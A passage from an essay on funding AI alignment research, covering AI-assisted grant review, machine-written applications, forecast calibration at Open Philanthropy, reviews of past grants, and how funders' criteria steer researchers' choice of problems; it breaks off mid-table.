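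Funders could also pay for results. In 2007 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that supplied poor countries with pneumococcal vaccines of a set standard. Under this arrangement, called an advance market commitment, the donors didn't have to predict which company would succeed. An alignment funder could similarly promise to subsidise any deception probe that caught 90% of lies in a secret test and wrongly flagged no more than one honest conversation in 100,000. Anyone could try, and the funder would only need to evaluate finished probes.

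The funder would still need good judgement to design the test. If the lies in the test differed from those a dangerous model would tell, companies might compete to build a useless probe. Much conceptual research has no result that a funder could specify in advance.

A fund that approved small requests in minutes could still spend hours on the legal and administrative work of paying each one. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post argued that this work grows with the number of grants, almost regardless of their size, and that payments to individuals or across borders add to it.

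### AI tools for evaluators

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons see the staff's star ratings, subject tags and a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. They also get a generous budget for language models and can choose how to use them.

SFF has added AI to its process in five to ten ways this year, according to a commenter who seemed to know the system from the inside. One tool compares a Recommender's notes with a list of seven features common in the most useful past notes, then suggests improvements, which the Recommender can ignore. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that 27% of reviewers who accepted similar suggestions at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference, changed their reviews. Such suggestions can therefore influence reviewers, though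 the changes don't necessarily improve the reviews.

There is more evidence on whether models can score proposals themselves. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model that anyone can download, performed best. They asked it to score each proposal ten times with differently worded prompts and averaged the scores.

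| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Model and the average reviewer score | 0.26 |
| Model and a single reviewer | 0.19 |
| Two reviewers | 0.24 |
| Model and a single panel member | 0.14 |
| Two panel members | 0.38 |

The model was therefore slightly worse than another reviewer at predicting a reviewer's opinion. It looks much worse compared with the panel members, but they had read the reviewers' scores and comments first, which probably made them agree more. Given two proposals, the model picked the one with the higher average reviewer score 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

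By a rough calculation, adding the model's score to those of three reviewers would provide more than half the benefit of a fourth reviewer, for almost no money. If errors are unrelated, the correlation between two judges is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Reviewers have a reliability of 0.24 here, and the model's score has a correlation of 0.19 with a reviewer's, so the model's reliability is about 0.19² / 0.24 = 0.15. The average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.49. Adding the model's score, with a suitable weight, would raise it to 0.53, while a fourth reviewer would raise it to 0.56.

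This assumes that the model's mistakes differ from the reviewers' and that reviewers' shared opinion is a good guide to quality. A human reviewer can also notice that a project is dangerous or that an applicant has misunderstood the problem. If several funders used the same model, it could make the same mistake for all of them.

For confidentiality, Thelwall and colleagues could use only models that ran inside a secure system. These models are much weaker than the best available in late 2026, and they saw only two sections of each application. Stronger models with the full text might do better, but the two reasoning models in the test did worse than Gemma. On the six-point scale, Gemma's average was higher than the reviewers' in every call and its scores were bunched much more closely, so a funder should use its ranking and ignore the scores.

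Sandström and Thelwall found similar results with 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The average correlation between model and expert scores was 0.22. Gemma 3 27B had the highest correlation, 0.33, when given only the title and summary. Its correlation fell to 0.24 with the full proposal, according to Thelwall and colleagues. The sample is small, but a model that predicts scores better without the full proposal may be basing its scores on topics that experts usually like. That would be a poor way to judge a theorist's proposal on an unfamiliar question. Neither study tested alignment proposals separately.

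The Spanish foundation la Caixa uses models to find applications that it can reject early. Two experts briefly read the proposals that the models score lowest, and the foundation rejects one without a full review only if both experts agree that it is weak. This has saved few reviews, but either expert can send a strong proposal that the models underrate to full review. An alignment fund could do the same with its first screening, where a mistaken rejection is usually final. Thelwall and colleagues also suggest relying on a model alone for some small grants, where expert review would cost too much, or where a funder would otherwise draw lots.

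### Machine-written applications

Applicants also use AI. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied proposals from two American universities to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), along with both agencies' published awards. They estimated AI use from the wording of the abstracts and found that it rose sharply from 2023, but unevenly. Many abstracts showed almost no sign of AI, while in another large group AI had changed roughly 10–15% of the sentences.

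Proposals with more AI-written text were closer to projects the agency had recently funded, even when Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same researcher. To check whether AI had only made the language more uniform, they had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewrites were about as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the ideas had become more conventional. Heavier AI use was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher at NIH, but with no clear difference at NSF. These are correlations, and researchers may use AI more when they propose conventional work. Still, a funder looking for neglected ideas has reason to worry, especially if it also uses a model that favours familiar topics.

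AI tools also make it easy to submit many applications. NIH (2025) found that they had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 in a single round. Since September 25, 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from each investigator, with a few exceptions. It also refuses applications that AI has "substantially developed", uses software to detect them, and can withhold money or end a grant if it discovers the AI use later. The University of California, San Francisco requires investigators to certify that they have followed the rule (*NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*).

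The limit is much easier to enforce than the ban, because NIH only has to count applications. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, so the limit affects few people. NIH also forbids its reviewers to use AI for their critiques, so applicants can produce text much faster than reviewers can assess it.

Limiting applications per person would help an alignment funder less, because the extra applications would probably come from many people who each apply once. If the Alignment Project had received another 800 expressions of interest, reading each for ten minutes would have taken 133 hours. Some applications need a different kind of attention. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander wrote that a few of the 654 applicants were suffering from "LLM psychosis", delusions linked to heavy use of chatbots.

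A score from an AI-text detector is a poor reason to reject a proposal, because a researcher who writes English badly may have used a model to polish an original idea, and a person may have written a dull proposal without any AI help. Fluent writing and a detailed plan used to be evidence that an applicant had spent time on a proposal. A model can now produce both in minutes, so funders have more reason to look at applicants' earlier work and talk to them. A 15-minute call with each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted applicants would take about 25 hours, compared with about 200 hours for all 800 applicants.

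## Checking grantmakers' forecasts against results

A funder can't tell whether its staff, outside experts or AI tools choose good projects until it compares their forecasts with the results. It needs to record the forecasts before making each grant, because people who know how a project ended tend to remember having expected it.

### Writing forecasts that someone can score

A forecast needs a date, a probability and an outcome that a stranger could check. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy collected such forecasts. Investigators who recommended a grant could fill in a table with each prediction, its date and its probability, leaving space to score it later as "true", "false" or "not assessed". The form included a suggestion to look through their write-up for hopes and worries to turn into predictions. Numbers also helped the people who approved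 grants, since an investigator who writes that success "seems likely" might mean 55% or 90%.

For the deception probe, a grantmaker might write:

- 50%: by June 30, 2028, the probe catches at least 80% of the lies in a test set that the funder has kept secret, and wrongly flags at most 1% of the honest statements.
- 20%: by the same date, it also passes this test on a model at least ten times larger.
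- 6%: by June 30, 2029, an AI developer confirms that it uses the probe on a model it has released.

These figures come from multiplying the estimates for the first three steps of the probe's theory of impact (0.5, 0.4 and 0.3). The grantmaker could instead predict a 40% chance that the probe succeeds on the larger model if it passes on the smaller one. But if the probe fails on the smaller model, nobody can score that forecast, and Open Philanthropy left such forecasts out of its statistics.

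If a grantmaker is well calibrated, about 80% of the things they give an 80% chance will happen. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | True | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | False | 0.64 |
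| 0.6 | True | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.28 |

Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25, slightly better than this grantmaker. But three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone. Even if the two events given an 80% chance really had that chance and were independent, at least one would fail to happen 36% of the time.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A grantmaker who correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect a score of 0.21 by writing 70% and 0.25 by writing 90%. Someone who badly wants colleagues to approve a grant may still write 90%.

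A useful forecaster needs resolution as well as good calibration. Resolution is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. A person who says 50% about everything will be perfectly calibrated if half of the events happen, but will have no resolution.

### Open Philanthropy's record

Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the practice to early 2016. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts across all the foundation's causes, and 1,345 of them were ready to score. Staff had scored 382 as true and 361 as false. They had marked another 115 "not assessed" because, for example, the wording was vague, checking would have taken too long, or the grant never happened. The remaining 487 were overdue.

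| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Prieto concludes that the foundation was reasonably well calibrated except when it was almost certain. Only eight forecasts were in the most confident group, but three of them failed. If each had a 95% chance of coming true and the outcomes were independent, three or more would fail less than 1% of the time.

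Investigators' mid-range forecasts were less well calibrated than the overall result suggests. Events given a 50–60%, 60–70% or 70–80% chance happened about two-thirds of the time in each range, so events rated 75% likely were about as likely to happen as those rated 55%.

Grant investigators' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.250 for always saying 50%. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, and the community on the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150. These comparisons are rough because the questions were different and those forecasters could update their answers, while grant investigators forecast each question only once.

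The score has three parts:

0.217 = 0.250 (uncertainty of the events) + 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution)

Perfect calibration would therefore have improved the score by only 0.004. The larger weakness was resolution, which could have been as high as 0.25. A well-calibrated forecaster who only gave forecasts of 31% or 69% would have had about the same resolution as the foundation. Most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes. Luke Muehlhauser suspects that people can improve their calibration just by reflecting on the limits of what they know, but that better resolution requires researching each question. Prieto isn't sure that the extra time would be worth it.

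Investigators usually scored their own forecasts. They could choose easy questions or interpret ambiguous results in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. The scored forecasts were not a random sample, because staff often left forecasts about active grants unscored until those grants came up for renewal. Another 57 forecasts had no end date, so they could only be scored as true.

In June 2026, Coefficient Giving still had the study on its website with the same figures. Most of the 1,448 forecasts that were not yet due in 2022 must have come due since then, so the foundation could now repeat the study with far more evidence. GiveWell did a similar check on its own grants, collecting 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. It found that its score was reasonable but its forecasting practice needed a lot of work.

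### Outputs are easier to forecast than impact

Prieto's examples include a 60% chance that a grantee will hire analysts within three months and a 70% chance that another will have staff in two more European countries. One investigator predicted with 80% confidence that the foundation would want to renew a grant. The foundation decides that outcome itself, so a grantmaker who wrongly admires a project can make the forecast come true. Another investigator gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would call the grantee's work "very good" after two years. That comes closer to measuring quality, but it depends on the choice of expert.

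Some causes have outputs that are close to the real goal. For example, one forecast was that an animal welfare group would win corporate commitments that would improve the lives of more than 20 million hens if companies kept them. An alignment paper has no comparable link to a lower risk of catastrophe. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser, 2016) distinguishes fairly tangible, near-term outcomes, such as those of criminal justice reform campaigns, from the speculative forecasts on which other grants depend.

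Waiting longer helps only if somebody wrote down a precise prediction. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined old forecasts about events at least ten years away and found that many were too vague to judge and that the facts needed to check the others could be hard to find. About half of Open Philanthropy's own forecasts covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. The longer ones were about as accurate as the rest. Prieto thinks this may be because investigators avoided long-range questions that looked hopeless.

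The study gives no separate accuracy figure for AI grants. Even if a grantmaker forecast every paper and hire correctly, donors would learn little about whether it had chosen the right problems. But checking forecasts of outputs can still reveal failures. If the deception probe doesn't work on larger models, it can't help in the way the applicants described, and the funder can find that out without waiting for a catastrophe.

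### Reviews of old grants

A funder that recorded no forecasts can still check how its grants turned out. The best-known attempt in this field is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which covers the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, at least two years after they were made. The fund also paid for community projects and videos, so the review was not limited to alignment research. Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two forums, followed up on a few, and judged whether each grant had met expectations.

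| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He describes the success rate as 30–40%, but by his counts 11 of the 23 grants (48%), accounting for 41% of the money, met or exceeded expectations. If all six unclear grants had succeeded, the share of successful grants would be 74%. The uncertainty is that large because many grantees had almost no public presence. When Sempere followed up on some of them, he found they had produced work but had not published it or had made it hard to find.

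"Expected" is also a loose standard here, because Sempere had to infer LTFF's hopes from write-ups whose reasoning he sometimes found opaque. Robert Miles's AI safety videos, which received $39,000, counted as more successful than expected. Their average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere adds that the real test is whether the videos produce researchers, donors or wider change in society, which nobody had measured. A community centre in Moscow counted as successful partly because its organiser said that the $50,000 grant had kept it open. The organiser probably knew this better than anyone, but also had an incentive to credit the grant.

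Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do better. This supports checking an applicant's record, but people who were already doing the work unpaid may also have been the most likely to continue without a grant.

Sempere published only two individual evaluations, because a mistaken one could harm a grantee and even a fair one could be painful. He shared the rest with some of LTFF's managers, some of whom found them at least somewhat useful. That seems a sensible compromise for grants to individuals. A funder could still publish the totals and let an outsider check the unpublished evaluations.

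More recent evaluations are hard to find. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, it asked people to judge the fund by its quarterly reports and promised the first before the end of the year. It seems not to have published one by early December. The reports are meant to break grants down by cause, size and assessed impact, explain a selection of decisions and include confidential grants in the totals. After four months, the fund can say much more about how quickly it replies than about what its grants achieved. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it hasn't evaluated the new fund yet.

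Track records can also lose much of their use when funds close. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, its fund for reducing catastrophic risks had relied since 2023 on two grantmakers it had assessed, LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, both of which are closing. Longview also runs a private fund for AI, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* offers the first report on that spending to potential donors considering more than $100,000, so most researchers and smaller donors can't learn from it.

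### Applicants whom nobody follows

Sempere's review, like most reviews of grants, covers only people who received money, so it can't show how much difference the grants made. Suppose 55% of a fund's grantees produced useful work within two years. The fund achieved little if 50% of similar applicants did so without a grant, but a great deal if only 10% did.

Following rejected applicants would also show which good projects the funder missed. Open Philanthropy's forecasts couldn't show this, because investigators made them for grants they recommended and marked some as "not assessed" when the grant didn't happen. A funder could therefore have a good Brier score on such forecasts even if it rejected many good projects.

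Funders have practical reasons for not following up with rejected applicants, who owe them nothing, may be annoyed and may have moved to another project. But LTFF received hundreds of applications a year, so contacting even a quarter of the people who narrowly missed out would have given it a useful comparison.

### Success stories chosen afterwards

Coefficient Giving's first $250,000 for the programme that became MATS is the usual example of a small alignment grant with a large effect. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, reports in Stanford Social Innovation Review that MATS has trained hundreds of people and that over 80% of them have gone on to work in AI safety and security. Many of them already wanted such a career when they applied, so the 80% doesn't measure how many careers the programme changed.

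The story also makes one early decision look more important than it was. After the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy paid $195,000 in three grants for what was then a two-month programme, then $1,008,127 for the second cohort. On these figures, the $250,000 was at most about a sixth of the money. Open Philanthropy knew more about the organisers and students when it made the later grants, so much of the credit may belong to its decisions to keep funding the programme.

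A funder that makes enough grants will have a success even if it chooses badly. If it makes 200 early grants and each has a 1% chance of a great success, it has an 87% chance of at least one. With a 10% chance per grant, it is almost certain to have one. A single success is therefore weak evidence of whether a funder's success rate is 1% or 10%, and the number of successes among the 200 grants is more useful.

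Coefficient Giving argues for hits-based giving by citing historical cases such as the Rockefeller Foundation's investment in the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution. These cases prove that a grant can have an enormous effect. But people study them because they succeeded, so a funder can't use them to estimate how often high-risk grants succeed.

Berger's article includes regrets and failures as well as successes. Berger writes that the foundation regrets being slow to fund work on lead poisoning, and mentions bets that failed but doesn't name any. A simple improvement would be to choose a year and a type of grant in advance, such as every alignment training programme that first received money in 2021, and report what happened to all of them.

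### Why the most attractive proposals disappoint

Grantmakers will tend to overrate the projects they fund even if their estimates are unbiased on average. Every estimate contains some error, and proposals that are overestimated are more likely to be funded. The results of funded projects will therefore usually fall short of the estimates.

The correction is to move each estimate towards the average for similar proposals:

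corrected value = prior + reliability × (estimate − prior)

The prior is the average value of comparable proposals. Reliability, as with reviewers' scores, is 1 if the estimates contain no error and 0 if they contain nothing else. If the prior is 4, a grantmaker's estimate is 10 and the reliability is 0.4, the corrected value is

4 + 0.4 × (10 − 4) = 6.4

A reliability of 0.4 is close to what three reviewers would achieve together with typical agreement for grant review. If the funding bar is 7, the funder should reject this proposal, even though its raw estimate was well above the bar.

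The correction can also change which proposal ranks first. Suppose a second proposal has an estimate of 8, but the grantmaker knows the team and the method well, so the reliability is 0.8. Its corrected value is 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2, higher than the first proposal's 6.4. Without the correction, a funder will favour proposals it understands poorly, because their estimates are more likely to contain large errors.

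The effect on a whole set of grants can be large. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals with an average value of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and its estimates have a reliability of 0.4. If it funds the ten with the highest estimates, they will have an average estimate of about 9.5 and an average true value of about 6.2, which is still much better than the average proposal. This gap between estimated and true value would appear even if the grantmakers were entirely honest, though an observer might accuse them of exaggerating.

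The formula assumes that values and errors follow normal distributions. It could shrink a correct estimate of an exceptional project far too much if a few alignment projects are worth hundreds of times as much as the others, and it could shrink a wrong estimate too little if grantmakers sometimes make enormous mistakes. The prior is also debatable, because an original theory may have few comparable proposals to base it on.

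Grantmakers can use past grants to estimate how reliable their forecasts are. If outsiders rated the results on the same scale as the original estimates, and results were on average 0.4 points higher for each extra point in the estimate, then 0.4 would be a reasonable correction factor for the next round's estimates. This is a better use of a retrospective review than labeling each grant a success or a failure.

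### A test that funders could run

The cheapest study would use applications that funders already have. For example, someone could compare the later work of LTFF applicants who scored between the fund's old and new bars, separating those who applied before the bar rose in November 2022 from those who applied afterwards. The comparison would be imperfect because applications were improving at the time and managers may have scored differently once the bar moved. It would still be more informative than looking at grantees alone, and it wouldn't affect new decisions.

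A funder could get a more reliable answer by funding some borderline cases at random:

1. Before the round, it asks all applicants for permission to contact them later and use their results in a study.
2. The grantmakers hold a partial lottery, in which chance decides only the borderline cases.
3. They record forecasts for every borderline applicant, both with and without a grant.
4. After two years, the funder pays everyone in the draw a small fee, perhaps $200, to submit their best work since applying, published or not.
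5. Three outsiders rate each submission without knowing who won a grant. Someone first removes names and thanks to funders.

Paying for submissions would reduce the problem Sempere had with unpublished work. Unsuccessful applicants may still be less likely to reply, so the funder should search for the work of people who don't respond and report how many it couldn't find. Because the field is so small, some raters will recognise a project. They can tell the funder when they do, and the funder can check whether excluding those ratings changes the result.

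Some losers will find money elsewhere, which makes the grants look less useful than they are. Suppose 55% of the winners and 40% of the losers produce useful work, a difference of 15 percentage points. If 40% of the losers got similar grants from other funders, only 60% went without one. Assuming the other funders' grants worked equally well, the estimated effect of a grant is 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 percentage points.

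The main obstacle is the small number of applicants. Suppose a grant improves the quality of someone's work by half a standard deviation, which is a large effect, and three outsiders agree about results only as much as reviewers usually agree about proposals. The study would then need about 145 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. A fund with 30 borderline cases a year would take almost ten years to fill both groups, but five similar funds could do it together in two.

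The extra cost would be modest, at about 3% of the grant money. With grants of $50,000 each, the winners would receive about $7.3 million, which the funders would have spent on borderline cases anyway. Three ratings of each of 290 submissions, at two hours per rating and $100 an hour, would cost $174,000, and the fees would add $58,000.

Such a test would measure what money does for applicants near the funding bar. The best grants could do far more, but a funder can't ethically or sensibly fund its strongest proposals at random to find out. It can instead ask the same outsiders to rate results from clear winners and a sample of clear rejections, mixed in with the borderline applicants' results. If the clear winners' work is rated no better than the funded borderline applicants' work, the funder's scores aren't identifying what the outsiders consider better research. If the raters keep the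 files, a second panel can read them in five years, when people may know more about which ideas mattered.

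## How funding criteria affect which problems researchers choose

A funder that follows up on its grants and rejections learns only about projects that somebody proposed, and researchers choose what to propose partly by guessing what funders want. Some critics think this guessing does more damage than any single bad funding decision. They argue that funders prefer clear milestones, quick results and familiar methods, which draws researchers towards problems they can study on today's models and away from harder problems that may matter more.

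For example, someone who has ideas for both the deception probe and the theorist's definition of deception has a good reason to apply with the probe even if the definition would be more useful, because the probe's results are easier to promise and to check.

The charge is that funding changes what people work on and that the neglected problems matter more. Studies of other sciences can test the first claim, but the second depends on what it will take to make very capable AI safe, and alignment researchers disagree about that.

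### Looking under the streetlight

John Wentworth, an independent researcher whose work on natural abstractions LTFF funded, made the best-known version of the argument in late 2024. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares most alignment researchers to the man in the old joke who loses his keys in the dark and searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He argues that people who start with the hardest questions usually get stuck, and many leave or switch to something easier. Those who pick easier problems get results, which bring them jobs, grants and students, and newcomers then learn from them what alignment research is. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he thinks could make progress where there is no obvious place to start.

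This can happen without anyone being dishonest, and funders are only part of the explanation. Even if every grant were unconditional, researchers would still prefer problems they can solve, because they also want to publish and to feel that they are making progress. A funder could strengthen or weaken this preference, but couldn't remove it by changing an application form.

One respondent to Wentworth agrees that most work on aligning current kinds of AI is "basically streetlighting", but calls the verdict on the whole field a nirvana fallacy, which means rejecting something useful because it isn't perfect. The respondent cites the history of AI, in which older researchers in language and vision insisted that neural networks learned only syntax, or had no model of the world, and so had made no progress towards real intelligence. Those networks led to today's most capable systems. Work that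 looks superficial to people with a theory of what matters can therefore turn out to be the main route to progress.

The analogy is imperfect because people who built neural networks could see the networks' error rates fall, which gave them evidence against the sceptics long before the sceptics gave up. Alignment researchers have no such measure for systems far more capable than people. But the reply shows that a problem can look fundamental and still not need solving first. Work on current models can also be useful even if the results don't carry over to more capable systems, for example by persuading governments or companies that a risk is real.

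Open Philanthropy agreed with part of Wentworth's diagnosis. In its 2025 call, it wrote that many techniques for early transformative AI "seem likely to break down once AI capabilities advance far enough", because they rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely. It wanted fundamental research that could lead to something more durable. Yet researchers could test all eight of its starred areas on existing models, while two of its three high-bar areas were conceptual research and new approaches to superintelligence. The foundation said, however, that it didn't intend the list to show which research directions were objectively most important.

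### A critic's review of the funders

*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* credits Open Philanthropy with unusual openness and some good grants for training and career changes, but criticizes it for spending heavily on model evaluations, interpretability and academics whose work cannot scale to superintelligence. Its author appears to be plex, whose volunteer projects include a public list of AI safety funders. According to the review, many grantees have a reasonable next step but no plan that works backwards from success. The review also argues that the foundation relies too much on "legible signals of worthiness", such as credentials, and misses strange projects that could matter a lot.

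The review makes similar complaints about other funders. It says that most of the Alignment Project's research priorities avoid the hard part of alignment, and suggests adding agent foundations and "deconfusion", which means working out what the right questions are. It argues that Schmidt Sciences limits itself by funding mainly academics. It praises SFF highly and says LTFF had good taste but was slow and short of money.

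This opinion is informed but hard to check. plex briefly looked through five years of Open Philanthropy's grants about a year before writing the review, but it doesn't include a count of how many fell into each category. plex also admits to having seen few of the Alignment Project's grants. Some of the funders have given money to projects that plex helped, and some of plex's friends depend on these funders. In a reply, Manifund challenged plex to judge its regrantors by their grants instead of their "vibe", and pointed out that one of the people the review criticised hadn't made a grant yet.

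According to the review, such disputes last so long because a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence may learn which research helps only when it is too late, whereas an investor finds out which companies succeed. The best plex can suggest is to ask people with very good technical and strategic judgement, but funders who disagree with plex also think they are doing this.

After publishing the review, plex had three calls with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and partly changed their mind. In a comment under *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, plex wrote that the foundation was institutionally capable of funding the neglected work but mostly didn't, because most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to see why the work might help. In plex's view, some grantmakers, including Jake Mendel, had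 a fair amount of that understanding.

plex blamed organisational inertia, but mostly the conversations that could have taught the grantmakers more. Most people who talk to a grantmaker want money, so the grantmaker can't easily tell an honest explanation from a pitch. Many people who understand the hard theoretical problems are also bad at describing experimental work in terms that its supporters would accept, so grantmakers have less reason to trust their criticism. If plex is right, changing the criteria would achieve little until somebody at the foundation could apply them to theory.

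### Selection, rewriting and entry

Funding can change a field's mix of topics in several ways, and they do different amounts of harm. Suppose a funder prefers the probe to the definition:

| What happens | What the field loses |
|---|---|
| The theorist applies with the definition, and the funder rejects it | The definition, unless the theorist finds other money or works unpaid |
| The theorist describes the definition as preparation for a probe, wins the grant and works on the definition anyway | Some time, and the funder's accurate picture of what it is paying for |
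| The theorist gives up the definition and trains a probe | The definition |
| Someone from outside alignment sees the call and trains a probe | Nothing, unless their project takes money or mentors from the theorist |

The first row is selection. The next two are rewriting, which may or may not change the research itself, and the last is entry.

The share of researchers who work on theory, which critics often point out is small, can fall either because funding draws new people into experiments or because theorists switch to them. Suppose a field has 60 theorists and 140 experimenters. If a call for proposals attracts another 100 people to experiments, the theorists' share falls from 30% to 20%, but there are still 60 of them. If 20 theorists switch to experiments instead, the share also falls to 20%, but the field has lost a third of its theorists.

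Coefficient's staff describe both changing what applicants propose and bringing new researchers into the field. Mendel lists "steering applicants to better-targeted or more ambitious proposals" among his main activities. A colleague writes that he funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. A list of topics can also influence people who never apply. Another commenter uses Open Philanthropy's 2025 call to get people who ask for help moving into the field thinking about which experiments to run and which skills to learn. These are impressions from people who like the foundation's work, and nobody has checked how many of the newcomers would have entered the field anyway.

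A researcher can also take the money and ignore the funder's preferences. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, on changing specific genes in mammalian cells. NIH funded the grant, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project. It worked, and the reviewers of the 1984 renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007. We know the story because the project succeeded. By Capecchi's own account, failure would have ended the grant, so most researchers in his position had a strong reason to follow the reviewers' advice.

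### Funding what the evaluators know

Open Philanthropy admitted that its 2025 list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew. According to the colleague, Mendel understands interpretability and theory better than other areas, so he can evaluate those proposals faster and is more comfortable defending them to others. The colleague thinks the foundation therefore made more grants in these areas, and more varied ones. An evaluator who knows an area only slightly may recognise a good proposal but hesitate to argue for an unusual one, and a busy evaluator will be tempted to start with applications that take less time to understand.

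The colleague gives no list of grants from before and after Mendel joined, so the comparison is with an imagined foundation without him. It is still useful evidence because the colleague was admitting their own weakness. It also suggests that the bias is not permanent, if hiring one specialist was enough to change two areas.

The effect of a moderate bias could grow if researchers move toward the areas that get funded. Suppose there are 100 good proposals in a familiar area and 100 in an unfamiliar one, and evaluators recognise and fund 80 of the first group and 40 of the second. If the next round's 200 good proposals are split in the same proportion as those grants, about 133 will be in the familiar area and 67 in the unfamiliar one. At the same recognition rates, evaluators will then fund about 107 and 27.

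| Round | Good proposals, familiar area | Good proposals, unfamiliar area | Ratio of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 133 | 67 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 160 | 40 | 8 to 1 |

After three rounds, an evaluator might reasonably say that the unfamiliar area attracts few good proposals. But if researchers ignored the funding results and kept proposing what they liked, the ratio would stay at 2 to 1. The size of the problem therefore depends on how easily researchers change direction.

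### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The best evidence comes from medical research. The NIH lets scientists propose their own topics, but also issues calls with money set aside for particular subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH data to estimate how scientists respond to these targeted calls, accounting for competition among scientists.

*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that scientists mostly pursued funding calls close to their existing work. Being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists also responded to larger sums, but much less strongly.

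An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. A funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers describes as a qualitatively small difference. Those figures imply a starting point of about $333,000 a year. If the same ratio applied to the theorist, whose project costs $120,000 a year, a funder would have to offer $480,000 a year for a similarly small change.

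This suggests that established researchers don't drop their interests whenever a funder publishes a new list. Selection seems to be the larger effect, since most people who answer a call already worked close to its subject. If so, the runaway ratio in the table would also grow much more slowly.

Alignment researchers may be easier to steer than medical researchers. A scientist who ignores a targeted NIH call can still apply for an ordinary NIH grant on a topic of their choice, whereas an alignment theorist whom Coefficient turns down may have to change topic or leave the field. Many alignment applicants are also new, with no laboratory, reputation or ten years of specialised knowledge to give up, so a list of topics may influence them far more than it influenced the scientists Myers studied. But a mathematician may find it harder to become a good machine learning engineer than a biologist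 does to study a related disease.

Steering researchers toward particular topics also appears less wasteful than its cost suggests. In the 2018 version of the paper, Myers thought targeted and untargeted research had similar costs and benefits. The published version suggests that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. The change between versions is a reason not to rely heavily on either, but neither supports the view that targeted calls generally make science worse.

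### Freedom to fail

Grant conditions can also affect how much risk researchers take within their own subject. Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private research organisation, with similar scientists who depended on NIH grants.

Hughes chooses "people, not projects". It appointed most of the scientists in the study for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and was fairly lenient at the first review. Scientists it dropped kept some funding for another two years. According to MIT News, a typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a defined project, and the money stopped at once if NIH didn't renew it.

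Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. The prizes were small enough that the winners still needed NIH money. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the Hughes scientists.

| Outcome | Hughes scientists compared with prize winners |
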